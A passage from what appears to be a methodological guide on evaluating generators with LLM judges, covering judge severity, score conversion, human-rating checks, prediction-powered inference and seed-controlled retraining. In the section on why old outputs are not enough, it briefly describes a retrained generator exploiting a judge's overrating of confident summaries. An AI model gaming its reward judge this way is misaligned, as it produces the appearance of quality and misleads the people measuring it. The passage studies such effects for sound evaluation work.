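After linear equating, the new judge's mean score for the old outputs is within about 0.3 points of the old judge's, but its mean for the new outputs is 0.95 points higher than the old judge's. If the two judges' scores on the anchors correlate at 0.7, each converted mean has a margin of sampling error of roughly ±0.25 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.95-point gap. The conversion reduces the interaction only from 1.5 points to about 1.3, so the judges' different spreads account for only about 0.2 points of it.

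A better-fitted line would not help. The new judge put the new generator ahead, the old judge put it behind, and any line with a positive slope keeps it ahead. A curve can reverse two means if the two sets of scores have different shapes, so the team should also look at individual outputs. It can take every output that $J_1$ scored between 5.5 and 6.5 and compare $J_0$'s scores for the old and new ones. If $J_0$ consistently scores the old ones higher, the judges disagree about the kind of output, and no function of $J_1$'s score alone can remove the disagreement. (Noise in $J_1$'s scores would tend to produce the opposite gap here, because the new generator has the higher mean with $J_1$.)

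Fitting a separate conversion for each generator would be a mistake, because it would remove the miss only by forcing $J_1$ to repeat $J_0$'s verdict on each one. Adding a term to the Rasch model for severity toward a particular generator is a subtler version of the same mistake, since with only these two judges the term would only restate the interaction. Sachdeva and Boudol could interpret such terms because they had taken the quality values from human ratings.

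Conversions also fail in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* fitted a line on 24 anchors and required it to explain two thirds of the mean difference between judge versions on other proposals. The line failed for both families tested, Qwen and Gemma. When it was fitted on 40 or more proposals from the wider pool, it typically removed over three quarters of the Qwen difference. For Gemma, it still failed in 77% of draws with 80 proposals, which is consistent with Gemma's scores shifting in opposite directions on weak and strong proposals. Even a line fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Some of that variation is ordinary noise, but each version change reordered the proposals more than rescoring them with the same version did.

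The paper therefore recommends conversion only after two other checks. If more than half the anchors receive the same score from the new judge, or if it barely separates clean anchors from flawed ones, the team should not use that judge. If the new judge reorders the anchors more than repeated scoring would, the team should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. Conversion is appropriate when the judge has only shifted. It is most useful when the old judge is no longer available, because saved anchor scores are enough to fit the conversion.

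### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The largest of these severity studies is Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, which is also the source of the version changes described earlier. He registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The audit covers the 977 Portuguese essays and another 1,400 in English, and each available judge scored every essay three times. The project took about 110,000 calls and cost roughly $460.

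Twelve judges scored the Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so a developer who picks judges by correlation can't tell which ones are harsh. On the English essays, the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, whereas the judges' severity spanned 15% to 33% of it.

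All five version changes shifted severity by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was the 133-point drop from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Fitting each version separately to 100 human-scored essays reduced this spurious decline to 0.1 points on average, though any single correction would typically be off by 6 or 7 points.

The conversions did much less for individual essays. Using 100 anchors, Sunkavalli converted each judge's scores to the human scale and measured the typical error (the root mean square) on 400 essays that he had held out:

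| Conversion | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

The gap between the offset and the linear version is too small to show which is better. Equipercentile equating did worse because it fit noise in the anchor sample. More anchors would not help the offset much, since its error fell only from 167 with 10 anchors to 162 with 30. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays and from errors in the human scores.

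We can also use the anchors to detect a change in the judge. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions and running a paired test would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also looked for differential severity. Compared with the human scores, the judges averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points too low on the strongest fifth. Much of this pattern could be regression to the mean rather than the judges avoiding both ends of the scale. An essay can land in the top fifth because its human rater was generous that day, and a judge that doesn't repeat the generosity will seem harsh on strong essays even if it isn't.

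The English essays had two independent raters, which allowed a better test. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. In two of the four essay sets, all 11 remaining judges still compressed the scale. One set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. Differential severity was therefore real, but its direction depended on the essays. If a team sorts outputs by one noisy score and then measures severity against that same score, the score's errors will distort the measurement.

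Two of the registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap, 0.029 on the agreement scale, was far below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could only have detected large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible. He also expected new versions of a judge to change in severity but not in agreement with people, a pattern he called silent drift, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five version changes.

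The audit has several weaknesses. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, who ran all the judges on a single platform, so a change in the serving software could be mistaken for a change in the model. The human reference for the Portuguese essays comes from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who scored it. The tests of conversions and of the 20-essay check came after registration, so they are exploratory. Rewording the English rubric also changed the judges' order of severity considerably, so the English ranking may not hold under another prompt. The wide spread between judges is better supported, because it appeared in both languages and doesn't depend on the human reference's zero point.

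### Raters of hate speech and of summaries

Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the Rasch model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. An earlier project had placed the comments and ten survey questions on a scale calibrated by human annotators, so the models' severities could be compared with people's. All nine were less severe than the median person, which here means they flagged comments more readily, because higher answers stand for more hateful content. Across 33 models, generally more capable models tended to be more severe ($r = 0.52$), which brought them closer to the human raters.

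A single severity value described these models poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary by survey question and found a significant departure from its general severity in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than their general severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. When severity could vary by the group a comment targeted, 82 of 126 departures were significant. Reversing the order of the questions also made the four least capable models significantly stricter.

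In the study, the thresholds for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order, so "strongly agree" could require less of the quality being rated than "agree". A conversion would hide this problem. The models still agreed well with one another on violence, so good agreement does not guarantee that each step up the scale means more of the quality. The usual repair is to merge adjacent answers before comparing raters. The study covers mostly English comments written by people, with one rating per model and comment, so its severity estimates shouldn't be applied to judges of model outputs.

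Cong and colleagues compared 17 small open-weight judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the distance between the actual ratings and the fitted model's predictions, and called the result residual hardness. A high value means that the raters remain erratic on that case even after the model adjusts for quality, severity and the difficulty of the criterion.

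The judges' estimates of quality correlated with the human estimates at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. The judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. When the comparison included only expert raters and the larger judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for hardness. Noise may explain some of the weak correlation, since each human value rests on at most eight ratings. Even so, the difference between criteria remained after the team excluded poorly fitting raters.

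This is a reason to convert and compare a retrained generator's scores criterion by criterion. If the stricter reward has mainly changed how often outputs contradict their source, the total score depends on the criterion where these judges were most erratic, and an offset fitted on total scores would hide that.

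## Check both judges against human ratings

In the running example, the new judge scores the new generator 0.9 points ahead, while the old judge scores it 0.6 points behind. Converting their scores to one scale doesn't resolve the disagreement. Human ratings can, because they don't depend on either judge. They are slow and expensive to collect, so a team will usually have them for perhaps a hundred outputs per generator. The result depends heavily on how the team picks those outputs and combines their ratings with the much larger set of judge scores.

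### Collecting the ratings

Raters should see the outputs of both generators mixed in random order, without knowing which generator wrote an output or what score a judge gave it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting by language models, hid both facts from raters when it checked its judge on 170 reasoning traces. Each rater should also get about the same share of outputs from each generator, because if a strict rater gets most of the new generator's outputs, that rater's severity will look like a loss of quality.

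A small random sample may contain few very good or very bad outputs. To avoid this, the team can sort each generator's outputs by score, cut the list into thirds and draw equally from each third. If it draws extra outputs from the ends of the scale, it has to give them less weight when computing a mean. Agreement figures will also look better than they would on ordinary outputs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns of this for its 300 rated samples, which were stratified to widen the range of scores.

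At least two people should rate each output, because with single ratings nobody can tell a rater's noise from a judge's error. The drawback is that 100 outputs rated twice give a less precise mean than 200 rated once. The team should report how well the raters agreed and how it combined their ratings, since the combining rule can change the result. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses, an error counted only if both raters flagged it independently. If each rater catches 80% of the real errors, that rule records only 64% of them, and an accurate judge will seem too harsh. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

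Raters should give an overall rating before they see any rubric. A rubric draws attention to the criteria the judge already applies, so people who have just read it may overlook what it leaves out. *Tiny Moves* gave its raters the judge's exact prompt, which works well for checking whether the judge follows its instructions but poorly for testing the instructions themselves. Raters can then score each criterion, which helps locate any disagreement the overall ratings reveal.

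### Why old outputs are not enough

A team that validated its judge before training may need to do so again afterward. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a judge's accuracy on one generator's outputs may not carry over to another's.

Training makes this worse because it favours whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a judge overrates answers that end with a confident summary, and 2% of the old outputs end that way. The flaw barely changes the average score of the old outputs and may not show up in a sample of 100. If the retrained generator ends every answer that way, the flaw affects every new score, even though the judge hasn't changed. For the same reason, human ratings of the new outputs alone would be little help in checking the old score. The raters need to see both old and new outputs, and both judges should score every output the raters see.

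### What the agreement statistics show

Suppose people rate five outputs 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The judge's scores correlate perfectly with the human ratings and rank the outputs in the same order, but each score is two points too low. With a pass mark of 5, four outputs pass on the human ratings but only two pass on the judge's scores.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories such as pass and fail, after allowing for chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

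$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If people pass 90 outputs out of 100 and a judge passes all 100, they agree on 90%. But chance alone would also produce 90%, so kappa is zero.

| Statistic | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together | Constant harshness; a different spread |
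| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Whether the judge orders outputs as people do | Any error in level or spacing |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance on categories | How large the misses are, unless it is weighted |
| Mean absolute error | The typical size of a miss | Its direction; a judge that gives everything the same middling score |
| Mean signed error | Whether the judge is harsh or lenient on average | Misses that cancel out |

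*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several of these measures together because each can miss a failure that another catches. For example, the mean absolute error in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* was 0.42 on a five-point scale. That could come from scattered errors in both directions or from a judge that always scores slightly too high, and only the second would shift a mean score.

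Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports both kinds of error for two small judges that scored 300 GPT-2 responses out of 100. LLaMA-3-8B missed the human score by 27.7 points on average, with a signed error of +23.0, so most of its error was plain leniency. Qwen2.5-7B missed by 18.6 with a signed error of +9.5. Both judges gave identical scores on three repeats for more than 90% of the responses, but their correlations with the human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. (The nine raters correlated with one another at 0.967, which is so high for ratings of open-ended text that one may wonder how independent they were.)

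For scores with several levels, a weighted kappa penalizes large misses more than small ones, while exact agreement treats them the same. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a weighted kappa for this reason. Its judge reached 0.84 on one criterion, which would be hard to interpret without the range for pairs of human experts, 0.74 to 0.90.

Noise in the human ratings also limits how strongly a judge's scores can correlate with them. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of their average is $2(0.5)/(1+0.5) = 0.67$. Even a judge whose scores matched each output's true quality exactly would correlate with that average at only about $\sqrt{0.67} = 0.82$.

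The team can't answer the question about the retrained generator by computing any of these statistics over both sets of outputs together. In the running example below, the new judge has a 0.4-point bias towards the new generator. The pooled correlation with human ratings is about 0.70 with or without that bias, because 0.4 points is small compared with the ordinary differences between outputs.

### Whether the gap between people and judge differs

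The decisive test compares the judge's signed error (its score minus the human rating) on the two generators. An error that is the same for both cancels out of the difference between their mean scores, but if the judge is harsher on one generator, that difference is biased, and this test measures the bias directly.

Suppose the team draws 100 further outputs from each generator, has people rate them on the same 1-to-10 scale, and scores them with the new judge:

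| | Old generator $G_0$ | New generator $G_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| New judge's mean on the same outputs | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Human minus judge | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The new judge scores both generators slightly higher than the human raters do, and the gap is 0.4 points larger for the generator trained against it. If the difference between the human rating and the judge's score has a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of that 0.4 is $\sqrt{2 \times 1.2^2/100} = 0.17$. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

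*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Three people and a judge rated a random sample of work that participants had produced with GPT and Claude models. On average, the judge scored the GPT work 0.33 points higher than the people did, and the Claude work 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not conventionally significant (p = 0.07), but its confidence interval runs from about zero to nearly 0.4, so the result is only weak evidence that the judge doesn't favor GPT. A team that wants to rule out such a bias has to show that every value in the interval is too small to matter.

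### A corrected mean

The same ratings can correct the judge's mean. For any set of outputs, the average human rating equals the average judge score plus the average difference between the two. The team can estimate the first part cheaply on many outputs and the second on the rated sample:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[H(y_k) - J(y_k)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, $H$ is the human rating, the $x_i$ are the $N$ outputs that only the judge scored, and the $y_k$ are the $n$ outputs that people also rated. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The rated outputs must be a fair sample of that generator's work, but the judge doesn't have to be accurate. A poor judge only makes the differences between $H$ and $J$ vary more, which makes the result less precise.

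On the original 400 prompts, the new judge's means were 5.9 and 6.8. The corrected means are therefore

$$G_0:\; 5.9 + (5.6 - 5.8) = 5.7 \qquad\qquad G_1:\; 6.8 + (6.3 - 6.9) = 6.2$$

The new generator is better by 0.5 points. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the squared standard error of each corrected mean is $1.5^2/400 + 1.2^2/100 = 0.020$. The difference between the two means has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.040} = 0.20$, so the 95% interval is about 0.1 to 0.9.

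The human ratings also let us separate the change in true quality, $\Delta Q$, from the changes in the old judge's bias, $b_0$, and the new judge's bias, $b_1$. The judges' scores alone gave only $\Delta Q + b_0 = -0.6$ and $\Delta Q + b_1 = 0.9$. With $\Delta Q = 0.5$, the new judge's bias moved 0.4 points in favour of the new generator and the old judge's moved 1.1 points against it. The real improvement lies between the changes the two judges measured, closer to the new judge's. These results treat the human ratings as the measure of quality, so if the raters favour long answers, the corrected means will too.

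Human ratings alone would give a gain of 0.7. If they also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin is ±0.42, compared with ±0.39 for the corrected gain. So 800 judge scores add about as much precision as 12 more human ratings per generator would. In this example, the judge's scores have a correlation of only about 0.68 with human ratings, and the formula adds the judge's noise without scaling it down.

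A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{H} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bar{J}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where $\bar{H}$ and $\bar{J}_{\text{rated}}$ are the means on the rated outputs and $\bar{J}_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's mean on the larger set. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the corrected mean above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the human mean alone. In the example, the value that minimizes the variance is about 0.54. It gives a gain of 0.6 with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9, as precise as roughly 160 human ratings per generator without a judge. If the judge turns out to be useless, the best $\lambda$ falls to zero and the team still has its human ratings.

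### Why each generator needs its own ratings

The obvious way to save money is to measure the judge's errors on one generator and apply the correction to both. For pass-or-fail scores, a common method uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. With $p$ as the judge's pass rate, the estimated true rate is

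$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.6, an observed pass rate of 65% gives an estimated true rate of 50%. The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, so a weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies any error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive conditions under which the prediction-powered approach has a strictly smaller variance than this correction.

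Fiedler tested both approaches on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was nearly useless on Gemma's answers (a denominator of 0.09) but better on Qwen's (0.38). Its raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased this to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate calibration data for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that started at 5.9, above the true 4.8.

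That case is hard because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics, where the judge did better and the two models were nearly tied, correcting each model separately gave an estimate within about a point of the truth, but using shared error rates still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. A retrained generator is closer to its predecessor than Gemma is to Qwen, so sharing error rates might cause less error. But the team can find out only by rating some of the new generator's outputs, and with those ratings it would have most of what it needs to correct the new generator's scores separately.

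### Asking people only about the disagreements

If even 200 ratings are too many, the team can ask people to decide only the cases that the old judge passed and the new judge failed. Suppose both judges mark the old generator's 400 outputs as pass or fail:

| | New judge passes | New judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 210 | 110 |
| Old judge fails | 10 | 70 |

People review the 110 outputs in the upper right cell and find that 77 deserved to fail and 33 deserved to pass. The new judge was right on 70% of them, so most of its added strictness was justified. If people also review the 10 opposite cases, the team learns exactly how many more errors one judge made than the other across all 400 outputs, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on the 280 where they agree.

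This check cannot estimate how good the outputs are. Human review of the 110 disputed cases found 33 good outputs, but nobody has reviewed the other 290, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from 8% to 81%. The check also misses errors that the judges share, which are the errors most likely to survive a change of judge. It covers only the old generator, so it doesn't measure the change between generators. Adding a random sample of perhaps 30 outputs from each cell where the judges agree would allow a weighted estimate of the pass rate. It would also keep raters from assuming that every case is disputed.

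An audit of a coding benchmark has the same strength and limit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for.

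So a low score can come from a grader that rejects good work, even when the grader is a program. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The audit reviewed problems that were often failed, so it can't show how often the tests accept bad solutions. Human reviewers had also missed dozens of the faulty problems, even though three experts checked every problem for such faults when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and has since audited that benchmark too.

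### CogEvol's stricter judge prompts

*CogEvol* compares scores from the judge prompts in its web-page reward with human ratings. Scores from the earlier prompts clustered near the top of the five-point scale. For scientific correctness, 91% of the pages from a 27-billion-parameter base model got the maximum. The team rewrote the prompts with concrete descriptions of each grade and rescored the same pages, 500 from that model and 500 from a 4-billion-parameter one.

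Scores fell on all six criteria for both models. The larger model's average across the criteria fell from 4.37 to 3.34, and the smaller model's fell from 3.50 to 2.37. The pages were identical, so the new prompts caused the whole drop. The average drop was about the same for both models, but on scientific correctness the smaller model lost 1.83 points and the larger lost 1.34, widening the gap between them on that criterion from 0.68 to 1.17.

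To test whether the new scores were also more accurate, *CogEvol* compared them with human ratings of 128 pages. Two models each generated eight pages for each of eight prompts. Each rating was an overall score from 0 to 5, given without knowledge of the reward.

| | Earlier prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judges only, Pearson | 0.609 | 0.715 |
| Quality judges only, Spearman | 0.672 | 0.741 |
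| Full reward, Pearson | 0.620 | 0.675 |
| Full reward, Spearman | 0.711 | 0.749 |

The team correctly argues that the revision did more than lower every score by the same amount, because a uniform shift would leave the correlation unchanged.

The higher correlation with human ratings doesn't show that the judge became better at recognizing quality, because scores can't go above 5. Suppose a judge would give four pages 5, 6, 7 and 8 if there were no maximum. With the maximum, all four get a 5. If the judge becomes three points stricter on everything, the scores become 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation can then rise because differences hidden by the maximum now appear, even though the judge is no better at telling the pages apart. This probably explains some of the improvement, since so many of the earlier scores were at the maximum. The change would still be useful for training, because GRPO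 gets no training signal from eight equal scores. But the argument was meant to rule out a uniform increase in strictness, and that remains a possible explanation.

The improvement is also uncertain. If all 128 pages were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.74 would run from about 0.65 to 0.81. With only eight prompts, the real uncertainty is probably larger. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate prompts. If it used these same pages, the figures for the winning prompts are somewhat inflated. For the full reward, which training uses, the rank correlation rose by only 0.038.

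The average scores still differ widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward that *CogEvol* calls hardened averaged 0.54 on the rated pages, more than twice the human average of 0.25. *CogEvol* attributes the gap to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale, which may well be true. But it refers to "the rater" and gives no figure for agreement between raters, so we can't tell whether the rater was severe or the judge was lenient.

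The rater found the 18 pages that the hard failure gate set to zero nearly worthless, which supports the gate. Their mean rating was 0.32 out of 5, or 0.06 on the common scale. *CogEvol* describes the disagreement on these pages as reversed in direction and larger. It is reversed, since the rater gave 13 of them more than zero, but it is much smaller than the overall gap of 0.29.

These results don't explain the 5.5-point gap on code playgrounds. The comparison doesn't separate the two models' pages, so it can't show whether the reward scored one model more harshly, and the rated pages don't compare the retrained generator with its old-reward twin. A direct test would have people rate code pages from both generators. If the difference between human ratings and the reward has a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, we could compare the two generators' average differences to within about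 ±13 points using the benchmark's 18 pages per generator. The team would need about 100 pages per generator to reduce that margin to 5.5 points.

### Tuning a judge to human ratings

A team can also use its human ratings to improve the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B on expert ratings of critiques (objections to arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy). The expert rated 100 critiques in one held-out set at 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Among these, the judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones before training. After training, it scored none of the 100 that high.

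The first two figures are a clear case of differential severity, and a team that validated the judge only on human-written critiques would have underestimated the problem. However, the figures may overstate the problem for ordinary text, because judge models filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, which would tend to leave the ones judges overrate.

The ranking results are evidence that the drop to zero did not come from the judge merely having stopped giving high scores. Lowering every score equally would not change the order, but the trained judge made fewer errors ranking pairs of critiques on all five test splits, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement also held for reworded critiques, so the judge had learned more than the style of its training examples. If a team replaced the base model with the trained one, a generator that wrote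 fluent but empty critiques would correctly receive a lower score.

The six rounds of tuning in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* went less well. There the team rewrote the judge's prompt and checked its scores against reference scores for 54 code repositories:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
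| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of stricter or more detailed instructions did not measurably improve the judge's agreement with the reference scores. The only improvement came from having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged. That gain was five repositories out of 54 in a single run, so it needs repeating. Still, the table is reason to doubt that a stricter rubric by itself brings a judge closer to the reference scores.

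The reference scores also have a weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and that a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. The judge agreed with the reference scores on 80% of the subset used to tune it and on 51.9% of all 54 repositories. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting. If the tuning subset was the 15 repositories with human scores, which seems likely, the judge agreed with the engineers on 12 of 15 and with the scoring model on 16 of 39. Some of the difference may then come from the scoring model's errors rather than from overfitting.

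An earlier prototype in the same project shows that a single statistic can mislead. An automatic optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's replies unreadable, so the software gave every repository a default score of 3. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. Any measure of ranking would have exposed the failure, because every repository had the same score.

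Human labels can also be wrong through no fault of the raters. In the project's contract reviews, an import error changed some verdicts from "violation" to "no violation", even where the reviewer's comment described the violation. The judge then marked correct answers as mistakes, and the optimizer deleted the rules that had produced them. If raters explain each score in a sentence, someone can find such errors by comparing a sample of the explanations with the scores.

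## Retrain the same recipe with only the reward changed

Human ratings can show whether a new generator is better or worse than the old one, but not whether the stricter reward caused the difference. Teams usually change other things between versions too, such as the base model, the training data and the length of training.

*CogEvol* suggests how much those changes matter. With the same data and number of updates, fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3.6-27B raised the slide score from 67.7 to 79.5. On the older base model, the web-page score was 88.4 after 6,710 updates and about 73.5 after 13,421. When the team gave weak page types more weight in the 4-billion-parameter generator's training data, its code-playground score rose by 9.8 points, nearly twice the 5.5-point gap that *CogEvol* leaves unexplained. Two released versions can therefore score very differently for reasons unrelated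 to the reward.

### Holding the recipe fixed

To isolate the effect of the reward, the team has to train again, starting every run from the same checkpoint and using the same prompts, algorithm, settings and number of steps. One group of runs (an arm) uses the old reward and another uses the stricter one. All the generators then answer the same new prompts.

Judges that weren't used to train any of the arms should do the scoring, because either training judge would tend to give higher scores to the arm trained against it. A reference panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used avoids this, though it can still share biases with the training judges.

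If the stricter reward combines several changes, two arms can't show which one mattered. Suppose the team has rewritten the judge's prompt and added a hard failure gate. Four arms (neither change, only the prompt, only the gate, both) would separate the two effects and show whether they interact.

The fixed settings may suit one reward better than the other. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares two training algorithms, notes that earlier work had tuned its default settings for the rival algorithm. Similarly, a learning rate tuned for the old reward can disadvantage the stricter one. The team can tune both runs with equal effort, or keep the old settings and disclose that choice.

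Retraining a small model is fairly inexpensive. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Judge fees were $4 to $19 per run in the two configurations they priced. At 27 billion parameters, several runs per arm may be too expensive, and a smaller generator may have to stand in.

### Why one run per reward is not enough

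Training is partly random, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different generators. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find elements on a screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts a run used, their order, and how outputs were sampled.

Suppose the team trains three generators with each reward, and a reference judge gives them these mean scores on the same 400 prompts:

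| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Stricter reward | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The runs trained with the stricter reward score 0.4 higher on average. Scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of the difference is $0.3\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3} = 0.245$. With only three runs per arm, the 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96, which gives ±0.7. The interval is about −0.3 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small loss.

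Resampling only the prompts would give a margin of at most ±0.2 if the prompt-by-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, and the interval would exclude zero. But that calculation treats the six generators as fixed, so it shows that these generators differ, not that training again with the stricter reward would produce the same advantage. With one run per arm, the team could have found anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 1.0, depending on the seeds.

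To estimate how many runs are needed, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. A difference of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3 takes about nine. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, gives figures that fit this formula. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, an experiment needs 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. The variation between checkpoints of one run can't replace $\sigma$, and neither can the variation between prompts.

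The size of $\sigma$ depends on the set-up and on what is being measured, so a team has to estimate its own. In *WinDOM*, three seeds of the best generator differed by at most 0.9 points on any of three tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, a larger difference than any change to the data or recipe made. Yet all three generators reasoned in Greek every time.

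A single seed can also give the wrong sign for the difference between two methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO on competition mathematics. With the seed used for the main experiment, the new method solved 8.6% of problems on the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With the other two seeds, GRPO was ahead by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The paper's main claim, about success within 256 attempts, held with all three seeds.

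Using the same seeds in both arms can greatly reduce the margin of error. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also compares a new method with GRPO, using three shared seeds. Scores varied between seeds with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points in the two arms, but the new method's lead was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1. The average lead is 2.2, with a margin of ±1.2 if we ignore the pairing and ±0.4 if we use it. Pairing helps when the seeds that give one arm higher scores also give the other arm higher scores. It would not help in the constructed example, where the leads are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.7.

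### Which checkpoints to compare

Which arm wins can depend on which checkpoints the team compares. Arms compared after the same number of steps may have learned different amounts. For example, a stricter reward that gives zero to all eight outputs in many groups changes the generator less per step.

Another rule is to compare checkpoints that have moved equally far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

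$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an output the trained generator $\pi$ writes for it. The formula averages how much more likely $\pi$ is than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write $y$. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) treats this distance as a rough sign of lost abilities and of over-optimizing the reward. It ranks methods by how much they raise the reward at the same distance.

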